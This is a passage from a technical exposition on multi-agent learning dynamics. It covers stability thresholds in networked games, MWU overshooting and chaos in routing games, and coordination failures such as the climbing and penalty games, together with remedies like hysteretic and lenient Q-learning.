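The simulations showed the same ordering. As agents were added, the smallest exploration rate at which play settled stayed constant in rings, rose slowly in stars and rose in proportion to the number of agents in fully connected networks. With random payoffs, this threshold rises only with the square root of the number of neighbours, because the neighbours' influences partly cancel. When all connected pairs play the same game, the influences can all push in the same direction.

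More exploration usually makes learning settle further from a Nash equilibrium. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues therefore start with an exploration rate that guarantees convergence, then repeatedly lower the rate of whichever agent could gain most by changing its strategy, until play stops settling. In tests on 500 random ring networks of 15 agents with two actions each, this brought the agents closer to equilibrium. But it requires a coordinator that can monitor all the agents and set their exploration rates.

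### When each player depends on only one other

Aleksander Czechowski and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2022 that chaos is impossible in a network where each player has two actions and a payoff that depends on the action of only one other player. The theorem holds for any number of players and any payoffs, under the replicator dynamic and other continuous-time rules in the follow-the-regularized-leader family.

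Suppose the players form a ring in which each is affected only by the one before it. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s probability of playing its first action, and let $z_i$ be its log-odds. Under the replicator dynamic,

$$\dot z_i = a_i + b_i\, x_{i-1},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend only on player $i$'s payoffs. Each $z_i$ responds to one other player, and always in the same direction, because the sign of $b_i$ never changes. John Mallet-Paret and Hal Smith showed in 1990 that the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which rules out chaos in a plane, also holds for systems with this kind of circular influence, however many dimensions they have, as long as the path stays away from the boundary.

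Hussain, Leonte and colleagues simulated such a ring with three agents. An agent earns 8.5 or 7, depending on its action, if it chooses differently from the agent before it, and 1 or 0 if it chooses the same. This is Jordan's game with unequal rewards. Play approached a limit cycle at low exploration rates and settled when there was enough exploration. Linearising the equations around the resting point gives a threshold exploration rate of about 1.8.

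Adding a fourth agent to the ring would change the game more than any modest adjustment to the payoffs. Four agents can alternate between the two actions, so each differs from the one before it and none gains by switching. With five agents this is impossible and the conflict returns, so in these rings it matters more whether the number of agents is odd or even than how large it is.

The theorem does not extend to games with three actions per player, where learning can be chaotic even with two players, as Sato and colleagues showed for rock-paper-scissors. It also does not cover learning in discrete steps, where Pangallo and colleagues found chaos with two players and two actions.

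### The order in which players move

In all these models, the agents update at the same time, which can itself keep them from settling. Suppose both robots in the door game start at door 0 and always choose the best reply to the other's last action. If they move at the same time, both go to door 1, then both return to door 0, and they collide forever. If they take turns, the first to move goes to door 1, and neither has a reason to move again.

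Torsten Heinrich, Marco Pangallo and colleagues showed in 2021 that the order of moves can matter just as much in large random games with more than two players. In their study, players move one at a time, each switching to its best reply to the others' current actions. When players move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium shrinks to zero as the games get larger, but when a randomly chosen player moves each time, they reach a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one.

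With a fixed rotation, the current profile and the player whose turn it is determine all later play, so if the same combination comes up twice, play repeats forever. With a random order, a different player may move when play returns to the same profile, which can take play out of the loop. This works only if more than one player gains by switching at some profile on the loop. In Jordan's game, exactly one player gains by switching at each profile on the loop, so a random order doesn't help.

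About 63% of large games with independent random payoffs have at least one pure equilibrium. With $m$ actions per player, a given profile is a best reply for all $p$ players with probability $1/m^p$. There are $m^p$ profiles, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. When learners fail to settle in such a game, there may still be an equilibrium that a different procedure would find.

This also weakens Galla and Farmer's conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable. They suggest that high-dimensional chaos would leave any learning algorithm with too little data to predict its opponents, but they simulated only one family of learning rules. Agents that move one at a time in random order reach pure equilibria without predicting anyone, though this requires exact best replies and a setting where agents do not all act at once.

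### Are real games like random tables?

Galla and Farmer argue that their map applies to individual games, because any payoff table is a possible draw from their distribution. If so, one could estimate $\Gamma$ from the table and $\alpha/\beta$ from the agents, then use the map to predict whether the agents will settle. But a particular table may be atypical of the distribution, so the prediction could be wrong for that game.

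Suppose two players each have 49 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally. Each player has 50 actions, and the correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.6. Galla and Farmer also used 50 actions in their simulations, and they found the most complex chaos at this correlation. But in this game, each token a player contributes returns only 0.75 tokens to that player, whatever the other does, so two learners with long memories steadily move towards contributing nothing.

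The map can also be wrong in the other direction. In the version of Shapley's game where the winner earns 5.5 and the loser 4.5, there is no pure equilibrium, and learners with long memories keep circling. The map predicts that they settle on one of several stable points, because the game is highly cooperative, with a payoff correlation of about 0.94. Checking the best replies for loops, as in the previous section, gives the right answer in both examples.

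Random payoff tables are misleading here because similar actions in them have unrelated payoffs. For example, the payoff from contributing ten tokens doesn't help predict the payoff from contributing eleven. In most real games, similar bids, prices or routes have similar payoffs. Sanders and colleagues chose the normal distribution because it assumes as little as possible beyond the size and correlation of the payoffs. That is reasonable when nothing else is known about a game, but it isn't evidence that real games have payoffs like these.

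Data on human players do not settle the question either. Galla and Farmer cite laboratory experiments whose pooled results suggest an $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.03, well inside the unstable region for large games with unrelated payoffs. The estimates varied considerably between games, and the participants had only a few actions available. Galla and Farmer warn against extrapolating from these experiments to large games.

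The random-table results are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how one game will turn out. They suggest that doubling the number of neighbours raises the exploration needed by about 40% when payoffs are unrelated. The stability calculations only locate the boundary where a single resting point stops being stable, so they do not show whether play beyond it will cycle, become chaotic or settle elsewhere. To test a particular system, it would be better to randomise only what is unknown. For example, the designer of a delivery network could keep the actual map and the rule that longer routes cost more, draw the remaining payoffs at random, and run the intended learning algorithm on the resulting games.

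## Crowding on shared resources

Many real resources, such as roads, servers and radio channels, get worse as more agents use them. Random payoff tables leave out this regularity. In a *congestion game*, which models it, each agent chooses among resources, and the payoff from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Every congestion game is a potential game, so agents who switch one at a time, each to improve its own payoff, cannot cycle as they do in Shapley's game. Learners can still fail in the simplest congestion game, which has two roads and one equilibrium that is also the best outcome for everyone. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) explains how this happens under MWU.

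### Two roads

A crowd of $N$ drivers makes the same trip every day, and a share $x$ of them takes road 1. Each road's cost rises in proportion to its traffic:

$$c_1 = s_1 N x, \qquad c_2 = s_2 N (1-x).$$

At equilibrium the two costs are equal, which happens when the share on road 1 is $b = s_2/(s_1+s_2)$. The total cost to all drivers, $N^2\big(s_1x^2 + s_2(1-x)^2\big)$, is lowest at the same share.

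The *price of anarchy* measures the harm done by selfish choices. For drivers choosing roads, it is the total travel time at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. If each road's travel time is linear in its traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 for finitely many drivers and at most 4/3 when each driver is a negligible part of the crowd. For these two roads with a large crowd, it is exactly 1.

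Larger crowds even have equilibria closer to the best possible outcome. When two drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road equals the number of drivers on it, the worst equilibrium has both picking at random. Their average travel time is 1.5, compared with 1 if they take different roads. For an even number $N$ of drivers, the ratio of the average travel time in the worst equilibrium to that under an even split is $1 + 1/N$, which falls toward 1 as $N$ grows.

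### When the equilibrium stops attracting

Suppose all drivers run MWU with learning rate $\eta$, start from the same probabilities and learn both roads' costs after each day. Costs are negative payoffs, so the MWU update becomes

$$x' = \frac{x e^{-\eta c_1}}{x e^{-\eta c_1} + (1-x)e^{-\eta c_2}} = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)e^{\eta(c_1 - c_2)}}.$$

The cost difference $c_1 - c_2$ equals $(s_1+s_2)N(x-b)$. Writing $a = \eta(s_1+s_2)N$ gives the map that Chotibut and colleagues study:

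$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}.$$

The number $a$ is total demand scaled by the learning rate. In log-odds the map is simpler, because each day subtracts $a(x-b)$ from $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$.

If the share is off by a small amount $\delta$, its log-odds are off by $\delta/(b(1-b))$. One day's update subtracts $a\delta$ from that, so the next day's error in the share is

$$\delta' = \big(1 - a\,b(1-b)\big)\,\delta.$$

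The error shrinks as long as the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is therefore stable only while

$$a < \frac{2}{b(1-b)}.$$

For an even split, the limit on $a$ is 8. At $a = 4$, a small error disappears almost entirely in one day. Between 4 and 8, the drivers overshoot by less each day and still settle. Above 8, each overshoot is larger than the error before it. When the two robots in the door game start alike, they follow the same map with $a = 2\eta$, so their limit was a learning rate of 4.

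For any fixed learning rate, the crowd therefore no longer settles once traffic exceeds a certain level, which Chotibut and colleagues call the carrying capacity. If 1,000 cars on two identical roads give $a = 5$, the capacity is 1,600 cars.

### Correcting all at once

Suppose the travel time on each road is proportional to the share of drivers using it, and is 60 minutes if everyone does. An even split then gives everyone a 30-minute trip. Let $a = 10$, and let 60% of the drivers start on road 1.

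| Day | Share on road 1 | Road 1 (minutes) | Road 2 (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 36.0 | 24.0 | 31.2 |
| 2 | 35.6% | 21.3 | 38.7 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 42.0 | 18.0 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 24.0% | 14.4 | 45.6 | 38.1 |
| 5 | 81.0% | 48.6 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| 6 | 16.1% | 9.7 | 50.3 | 43.8 |
| 7 | 85.1% | 51.0 | 9.0 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 14.6% | 8.8 | 51.2 | 45.0 |
| 9 | 85.5% | 51.3 | 8.7 | 45.1 |

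From then on, the share alternates between about 85.5% and 14.5%. The average trip takes 45 minutes, about 1.5 times the optimum. As $a$ grows, almost everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next, and the ratio of the average trip time to the optimum approaches 2, the worst possible value. At $a = 16$, the ratio is already about 1.92.

Every driver moves towards the road that was faster, and a driver who did so alone would save time. To get from 60% to an even split, one in six of the drivers on road 1 has to leave. At $a = 10$ about two in five leave, because each responds to the 12-minute gap without allowing for others doing the same. Adding drivers makes the overshoot worse, because the gap in travel times is wider at the same shares. A larger fraction of drivers then switches, while the fraction that needs to switch stays the same.

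The potential function doesn't guarantee convergence here, because it is guaranteed to fall only when one driver at a time switches to a faster route. In this example the potential is proportional to the average trip time, which rises every day in the table.

Crowd size affects stability because costs rise with the number of drivers. If the city widened both roads in proportion to traffic, $s_1$ and $s_2$ would fall as $N$ rose, $a$ would stay the same, and a larger crowd would be no less stable than a smaller one.

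Drivers do not have to be extremely reactive to reach the threshold. In the 60-minute example, $a = 8$ means that a gap of ten minutes multiplies the odds of taking the faster road the next day by about 1.95. Commuters may not behave like this, since many stick to a habit and few know the travel time on the road they did not take.

### Uneven roads and chaos

Chotibut and colleagues prove that, with an even split, the worst that can happen is alternation. When $a > 8$, all but countably many starting points lead to the same two-day cycle.

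If one road is better than the other, the equilibrium stays stable up to a somewhat higher demand, because MWU changes a share more slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. The limit is about 9.5 for a 70–30 split and 10.7 for a 75–25 split. But as demand rises further, the two-day cycle gives way to a cycle of four days, then eight, and so on until play becomes chaotic. Regular cycles reappear in some ranges of higher demand.

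The next table shows two runs with $a = 24$ and $b = 0.75$, which start a tenth of a percentage point apart.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1, first run | 50.0% | 99.8% | 51.5% | 99.7% | 44.6% | 99.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| Road 1, second run | 50.1% | 99.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 46.8% | 99.9% | 66.4% | 94.0% | 14.1% |

By day 9, one run has three quarters of the traffic on road 1 and the other has a seventh. The first run is passing very close to the equilibrium, which makes it look as if it has converged. Its error then multiplies by about −3.5 each day, and on day 14 only 15% of the drivers take road 1.

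Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every uneven split there is a demand above which cycles of every length exist. They show that a three-day cycle exists, and a classical theorem then implies the rest. At $a = 24$ and $b = 0.75$, one three-day cycle takes the share through about 42%, 99.9% and 83%. The same theorem implies *Li–Yorke chaos*, which means that there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. These starting points could still be rare, so the theorem does not prove that a typical crowd behaves chaotically. The evidence for that comes from their simulations, which produced both chaotic attractors and stable cycles. In some cases, two stable cycles with different average costs exist at the same demand, and the starting share determines which one the crowd follows.

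With three or more roads, chaos appears at high demand even if all the roads are identical. This happens because some starting points reduce the game to an uneven one between two roads. For example, if two of three identical roads start with equal traffic, their traffic stays equal, so together they act as one road whose equilibrium share is two thirds. The general proof groups all roads but one in the same way, so it also covers only special starting points.

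### Why the averages look healthy

The average share on road 1 converges to exactly $b$, whatever the demand. The log-odds change by $-a(x-b)$ each day, but Chotibut and colleagues show that they stay bounded, so the average of $x - b$ tends to zero. Much the same argument applies to matching pennies.

Unlike the learners in zero-sum games, these drivers do not have low regret. In the alternating example, a driver who ignored the traffic information and took road 1 every day would spend 51.3 and 8.7 minutes on alternate days, an average of 30. The learning drivers average 45 minutes because they tend to pick each road on the days when it is crowded.

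Both the regret and the excess cost depend on how widely the share swings. If $V$ is the long-run average of $(x-b)^2$, then

$$\text{average regret} = (s_1+s_2)N\,V, \qquad \frac{\text{average cost}}{\text{lowest cost}} = 1 + \frac{V}{b(1-b)}.$$

For the two-day cycle, $V$ is about 0.126, which gives the regret of 15 minutes and the ratio of 1.5. A traffic planner who checked only monthly averages would find the intended share of cars on each road and equal average travel times.

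A price of anarchy of 1 therefore guarantees nothing about a crowd that does not reach equilibrium. Theorists have extended many price-of-anarchy bounds to learners that never converge, but these extensions assume that regret becomes negligible, which does not happen when the learning rate is fixed and demand is high.

### Two drivers and a slightly different formula

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) first proved the overshooting, for just two agents choosing between two roads, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When both agents start with the same probabilities and use the same learning rate, their play follows the map above. In the paper's two examples, play ends in the two-day cycle when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, and is chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense when $a = 24$ and $b = 0.75$.

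The two-agent result required learning rates $\eta$ of 10 and 40, far above the usual values, so it is easy to dismiss as the product of a badly tuned algorithm. The later work on crowds answers that objection, because a large $N$ raises $a$ just as a large $\eta$ does.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also found that a small change to the rule removes the problem. Textbooks often treat two versions of MWU as interchangeable. The exponential version, used so far, multiplies a probability by $(1-\epsilon)^{C}$, where $C$ is the action's cost and $\eta = -\ln(1-\epsilon)$. The linear version multiplies it by $1 - \epsilon C$. In the example with $a = 10$, two agents who start at 60% go to 35.6% under the exponential version and almost exactly to 50% under the linear version with the same $\epsilon$.

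The linear version converges in every congestion game, with any number of agents and a different $\epsilon$ for each. The proof shows that the expected potential falls at every step until play reaches a fixed point. It matches the update to the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting statistical models of sequences, which improves its objective at every step for the same algebraic reason. If the fixed points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

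The theorem allows any $\epsilon$ for which $1 - \epsilon C$ stays positive, and its result depends heavily on this condition. The condition keeps $\epsilon$ below $1/C$, where $C$ is the largest possible cost, so agents must learn more slowly as demand grows and must know in advance how bad congestion can get. For a crowd on two identical roads, the linear rule behaves near equilibrium like the exponential rule with $a$ of at most 4, which is half the limit.

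### Other learning rules

Overshooting is not peculiar to MWU either. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, extended the analysis to a large part of the follow-the-regularized-leader family. The penalty for concentrating on one action, $r(x)$, must be symmetric between the roads and become infinitely steep near 0 and 1, which excludes the sum of squared probabilities. The map is then defined by

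$$r'(x_{\text{next}}) = r'(x) - a(x-b),$$

and the same calculation as before shows that the equilibrium is stable while $a < 2\,r''(b)$. For the entropy penalty $r''(b)$ is $1/(b(1-b))$, which gives back the limit for MWU. The time average still converges to $b$, and uneven splits still lead to chaos when demand is high enough.

Unlike MWU, some of these rules can have an equilibrium that attracts nearby starting points while other starting points lead to a cycle or to chaos. This happens in one example with $b = 0.61$ and a penalty that combines entropy with a second logarithmic term. Engineers often check a learning system by testing whether small disturbances around the equilibrium die out. The system in this example would pass that test but could still never settle if it started elsewhere.

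### What stops the overshooting

When demand is known and constant, a low enough learning rate eliminates the instability under MWU. But the rate has to fall in proportion as traffic grows, and a driver has no personal reason to respond more slowly because the city has more cars.

A learning rate that shrinks over time eventually brings $a$ below the limit. For two identical roads with $(s_1+s_2)N = 800$ and a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on day $n$, the value of $a$ is $800/\sqrt{n}$, which stays above 8 for the first 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the number of drivers also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, then $a$ never falls, and Chotibut and colleagues point out that the crowd can remain chaotic forever.

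Learning rates that adapt to experience or differ between agents do not reliably solve the problem. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) summarise several studies of such variants and conclude that complex behaviour persists, though memory loss can prevent chaos under certain conditions.

Memory loss has a mixed effect here, which a short calculation makes clear. If drivers discount their old log-odds by a fraction $m$ each day, the update becomes

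$$\ln\frac{x'}{1-x'} = (1-m)\ln\frac{x}{1-x} - a(x-b).$$

When $m = 1$, the drivers react only to yesterday's traffic. A higher share today then always means a lower share tomorrow, and a one-dimensional map with this property cannot produce chaos or any cycle longer than two days. But when the equilibrium is an even split, it is now stable only while $a < 8 - 4m$. At $a = 6$, drivers with full memory settle, but if they remember only yesterday, the share swings between about 93% and 7%. Forgetting damped a circling motion in the random games of the previous section, but here it removes the past experience that kept drivers from overreacting to yesterday's traffic.

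Having fewer agents adjust at the same time addresses the cause directly. If a random quarter of the drivers reconsiders each day, the crowd's correction near equilibrium is a quarter as large, and the limit for an even split rises from 8 to 32, but the crowd also responds more slowly when a road closes.

Evidence from more realistic settings is thin. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Anuja Meetoo Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. MWU and EXP3, a related rule that learns only from the chosen network, failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than a simple greedy rule. Appavoo's group attributed EXP3's poor results mainly to slow stabilisation. The simulations therefore confirm that theoretically guaranteed convergence can take too long to be useful, but they don't show that overshooting caused the failure.

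### Drivers who fear a rare disaster

Metaxas and Sapsis add something that real road users have, a changing belief about danger. Road 1 is now subject to a rare but very costly event, such as a severe accident, which drivers expect to be more likely when the road is busy. They share a belief $q$ about its probability and update it by

$$q' = (1-k)\,q + k\,(p_0 + p_1 x).$$

Here $p_0$ is the baseline risk, $p_1$ sets how much traffic adds to it, and $k$ is the speed at which the belief adjusts. The belief enters MWU as an extra cost on road 1, which replaces $x - b$ in the exponent by $x - b + cq$. The number $c$ combines the size of the disaster with the drivers' aversion to it. If $b \le cp_0$, everyone eventually abandons road 1. Otherwise there is an equilibrium with a smaller share on the risky road,

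$$x^* = \frac{b - cp_0}{1 + cp_1}.$$

In their main example, $cp_0 = 0.005$, $cp_1 = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, so fear lowers the share on road 1 from 30% to about 20%. The following limits on $a$ come from applying their stability conditions to this example and to one in which the risky road is the main road.

| Share without risk | No risk term | Very slow beliefs (k near 0) | k = 0.3 | k = 0.845 | Immediate beliefs (k near 1) |
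|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| b = 0.7 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 8.0 |

Part of the difference comes from where the equilibrium moves. If the risky road already carried less traffic than the other, fear makes the split more uneven, which raises the limit. If it carried more, fear moves the split closer to even, which makes overshooting easier.

How fast beliefs adjust also matters. After a crowded day on road 1, many drivers leave it, but the belief in danger is still high the next day, so fewer return at once. This delay dampens the alternation most when beliefs adjust fairly fast. If they adjust even faster, the delayed reaction starts a separate, slower oscillation. The conditions do not match the simulations exactly. At $k = 0.865$ they give a limit of about 18.4, while Metaxas and Sapsis report a stable equilibrium at $a = 19$.

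A crowd may also fail to settle even when the equilibrium is stable, whereas under plain MWU a stable equilibrium attracts every crowd that uses both roads. With $b = 0.3$ and $k = 0.865$, a stable equilibrium coexists with a three-day cycle at $a = 14$, and with two separate chaotic patterns at about $a = 15.5$. In the chaotic case, the starting points for each outcome are finely intermingled, so a slight change in the initial traffic or belief can determine whether the crowd settles. Plain learners would not settle at either value of $a$, since both exceed their limit of 9.5.

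At very high demand the comparison reverses again. The risk-sensitive crowd in the main example settles into a single five-day cycle, which an observer could forecast, while plain learners on uneven roads can be chaotic. These global results are numerical and come from two sets of parameters. The disaster never happens in the model, and only the drivers' estimate of it changes, so the simulations do not show how a crowd would respond to an actual accident.

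## Shared goals with costly miscoordination

Agents can fail even when they all receive the same reward. As in the door game, the shared reward is a potential function, so agents that improve it one at a time never cycle. They can still get stuck at an inferior outcome if reaching a better one requires two agents to change together and either agent changing alone would greatly reduce the reward.

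### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the payoff table's cell for their pair of actions.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

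The best outcome, 11, is an equilibrium, and so is the 7 in the middle. The agents don't know the table and have to learn from their rewards. At the start, each partner is still trying its actions at random, so the row player's three actions earn on average

$$\frac{11-30+0}{3} \approx -6.33, \qquad \frac{-30+7+6}{3} \approx -5.67, \qquad \frac{0+0+5}{3} \approx 1.67.$$

The best outcome requires row 1, but that row looks worst to the row player. The column player's actions average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so both agents begin to favour their third action and earn 5. While the column player stays there, the row player learns that row 2 pays 6 and moves to it. The column player then learns that column 2 pays 7. Claus and Boutilier observed this path from 5 to 6 to 7 in their simulations of Q-learning, and the replicator dynamic also follows it if all actions start out equally likely.

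The agents then stay at 7, because either one would earn less by changing alone. If the column player mixed columns 1 and 2, row 1 would be the best reply only if the column player chose column 1 more than 73% of the time.

Even the small improvements along the way require a partner who rarely explores. Suppose the column player mostly plays column 3 but explores with probability $\epsilon$, split equally between the other two columns. Row 2 then earns $6 - 17.5\epsilon$ and row 3 earns $5 - 5\epsilon$, so the row player switches to row 2 only if $\epsilon$ is below 8%. For the column player's next move, the limit is about 5%.

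Researchers call this effect *relative overgeneralisation*. An agent judges an action by its average result over many partner behaviours, most of which do not suit that action. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) defines a related term, *shadowed equilibrium*, by comparing the worst results when one agent deviates alone. An agent that deviates alone from the outcome worth 11 can get −30, but one that deviates alone from the outcome worth 5 gets at least 0. The 5 therefore shadows the 11, and it shadows the 7 in the same way, although the 5 is not itself an equilibrium.

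Seeing the partner's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with *joint-action learners*, which observe the partner and keep a separate estimate for each cell of the table. A joint-action learner may have learned that the first cell gives a reward of 11, but it still weights that reward by how often its partner has played the matching action, so the resulting average is much the same as an independent learner's.

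They also argue that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if the learning rate and exploration fall suitably over time and the agents never stop trying every action. They do not show which equilibrium the learners reach. Garrido-Merchán points out that a central controller choosing both actions would not have this problem, because it could try all nine pairs of actions and keep the best.

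### How the penalty sets the threshold

A two-action game shows how the size of the penalty matters. Each agent either tries for a joint success or plays safe. If both try, each receives a reward of $G$. An agent that tries alone receives a penalty of $k$, and an agent that plays safe receives a reward of $s$ whatever its partner does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

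If the partner tries with probability $p$, trying pays $Gp - k(1-p)$ on average. This exceeds $s$ only when

$$p > \frac{s+k}{G+k}.$$

| Penalty k, with G = 10 and s = 2 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner must try with probability above | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Under the replicator dynamic, the log-odds of trying change at the rate $(G+k)p - (s+k)$. Two agents that start with the same probability of trying therefore reach joint success if that probability is above the threshold and end up playing safe if it is below. If both start at ½, they succeed only when $k$ is less than $G - 2s$, which is 6 here. The size of the penalty therefore affects which equilibrium the agents reach, even though neither agent incurs it at either equilibrium.

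Larger groups make the threshold harder to meet. If success requires all five members of a team to try, the probability that an agent's four partners all try must exceed the threshold. Without a penalty, each partner must try at least 67% of the time, and with a penalty of 30, at least 95%.

The two agents' rewards are not quite identical in this version, since only the agent that tries alone is penalized. If both were penalized, the threshold would be $(s+k)/(G+s+2k)$, which is always below ½, because playing safe would no longer protect an agent from its partner's attempts. Agents that started at ½ would then learn to try. The shared penalties in the climbing game do more harm because each agent has a third action that avoids them.

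### Experiments with the penalty game

Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty in a second game with identical rewards.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 10 | 0 | −k |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | −k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, the outer actions give an average reward of $(10-k)/3$ and the middle one gives ⅔, so the outer actions look worse once the penalty $k$ exceeds 8. The researchers ran joint-action learners 100 times at each of several penalties from 0 to 100, with two schedules for reducing exploration. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the outcomes with a reward of 10. At a penalty of 100, the researchers say convergence to the outcome with a reward of 2 is virtually assured.

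Matignon and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the exploration schedule. They ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds each, with independent Q-learners and a penalty of 100. The agents chose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where a higher *temperature* $\tau$ means more exploration. The temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed factor each round.

| Factor per round | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
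|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that reached a best outcome | 0% | 62% | 84% | 97% | 73% |

With a factor of 0.9, the temperature drops below 1 after about 80 rounds, which leaves the agents little time to discover that the outer actions can work. With a factor of 0.998, it is still about 12 after 3,000 rounds, so the agents are choosing largely at random. The best schedule is between these two, and a designer who does not know the game has no obvious way to find it. The success rate of 97% may also be partly due to the learning rate of 0.9, which makes each estimate reflect the latest reward much more than the long-run average.

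Matignon and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect more cleanly in a two-stage game by keeping exploration fixed at 5% per agent. The first agent can take a safe reward or enter a stage where both agents must choose matching actions. Q-learners reached the best outcome in all 200 trials when there was no penalty for a mismatch, but in 6% of trials when the penalty was 100.

### Conventions, exploration and noisy rewards

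Matignon and colleagues list five causes of failed coordination among independent learners: shadowed equilibria, continual changes in partners' behaviour, competing conventions, exploration by partners and random rewards.

*Several equally good conventions.* In the penalty game, the agents do equally well if both play their first action or both play their third. If each picks between these at random, they mismatch half the time and earn $(10-k)/2$ on average, which is −10 when the penalty $k$ is 30. Each agent's action is part of a best outcome, but the combination can be arbitrarily bad, as Garrido-Merchán notes. Repeated play usually solves this problem when mistakes carry little penalty. In a two-action game that paid 10 for a match and nothing otherwise, Claus and Boutilier's learners settled on a convention within about 50 rounds, and each of the two conventions emerged about half the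 time.

*Exploration by partners.* If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, at least one of them explores with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. At 10% each, this is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 81% for sixteen. One agent's exploratory action can also undo what another has learned. Suppose the agents in the climbing game have settled on row 1 and column 1, which gives a reward of 11, and the column player then tries column 2 once, which gives −30. With a learning rate of 0.1, the row player's estimate for row 1 falls from 11 to 6.9, and it stays with row 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls to −9.5 and the row player abandons row 1. Column 1 then no longer works for the column player either.

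*Random rewards.* One variant of the climbing game replaces the 7 with a reward of 14 or 0, each half the time. A row player that chooses row 2 and receives 0 cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its partner did something else. It should ignore a partner's passing mistakes but count genuine bad luck, and an independent learner sees only a low reward in both cases. (A later section covers noise that keeps disturbing agents after they have learned.)

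These causes make each other worse. Matignon and colleagues tested versions of the penalty game with two to five agents. With fixed rewards and a well-chosen exploration schedule, Q-learners succeeded in every trial at every group size. When the reward for the inferior outcome was random, their success rate was 98% with three agents and 6% with four.

### Learners that discount bad outcomes

Since many bad results early in training come from a partner's exploration, one remedy is to give them less weight. *Hysteretic* Q-learning uses a learning rate $\alpha$ for good surprises and a smaller rate $\beta$ for bad ones. In a game with one state, the update is

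$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r \ge Q(a), \\ \beta\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r < Q(a). \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the row player's estimates in the climbing game hover where upward and downward corrections balance. Against a random partner, that is about 6.7 for row 1, 4.8 for row 2 and 4.2 for row 3. Row 1 now has the highest estimate, and the column player likewise comes to prefer column 1.

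*Lenient* learners, which Liviu Panait and colleagues proposed in 2006, ignore many low rewards at first and fewer as they gain experience with an action. If the row player recorded only the best of every three rewards, its averages against a random partner would be 6.6, 5.4 and 3.5, which is again the right order. Learners become less lenient later because their partners explore less, so a low reward is more likely to reflect the action itself. Matignon and colleagues consider the method hard to tune because leniency and exploration have to decline together.

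The most optimistic rule is *distributed Q-learning*, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller published in 2000. It never lowers an estimate, and it changes the preferred action only when it finds a strictly better one, so agents can keep to one convention. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that it finds the best joint behaviour in any cooperative game without randomness.

All these methods can overestimate an action's value because it sometimes earns a high reward by chance. In the variant where the 7 becomes 14 or 0, two hysteretic learners that settle on the middle cell would value it at about 12.7 with the learning rates above. Its average reward is 7, but the estimate exceeds the 11 they could earn elsewhere. Distributed Q-learning would value it at 14. *Recursive FMQ* is designed to avoid this by mixing an action's best reward with its average, giving the best reward more weight the more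 often it occurs.

Matignon and colleagues tuned each method and ran it 500 times. The table shows how often agents reached the best outcome.

| Method | Penalty game, k = 100 | Climbing game | One random reward | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
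| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state, so its lead does not carry over to most practical tasks.

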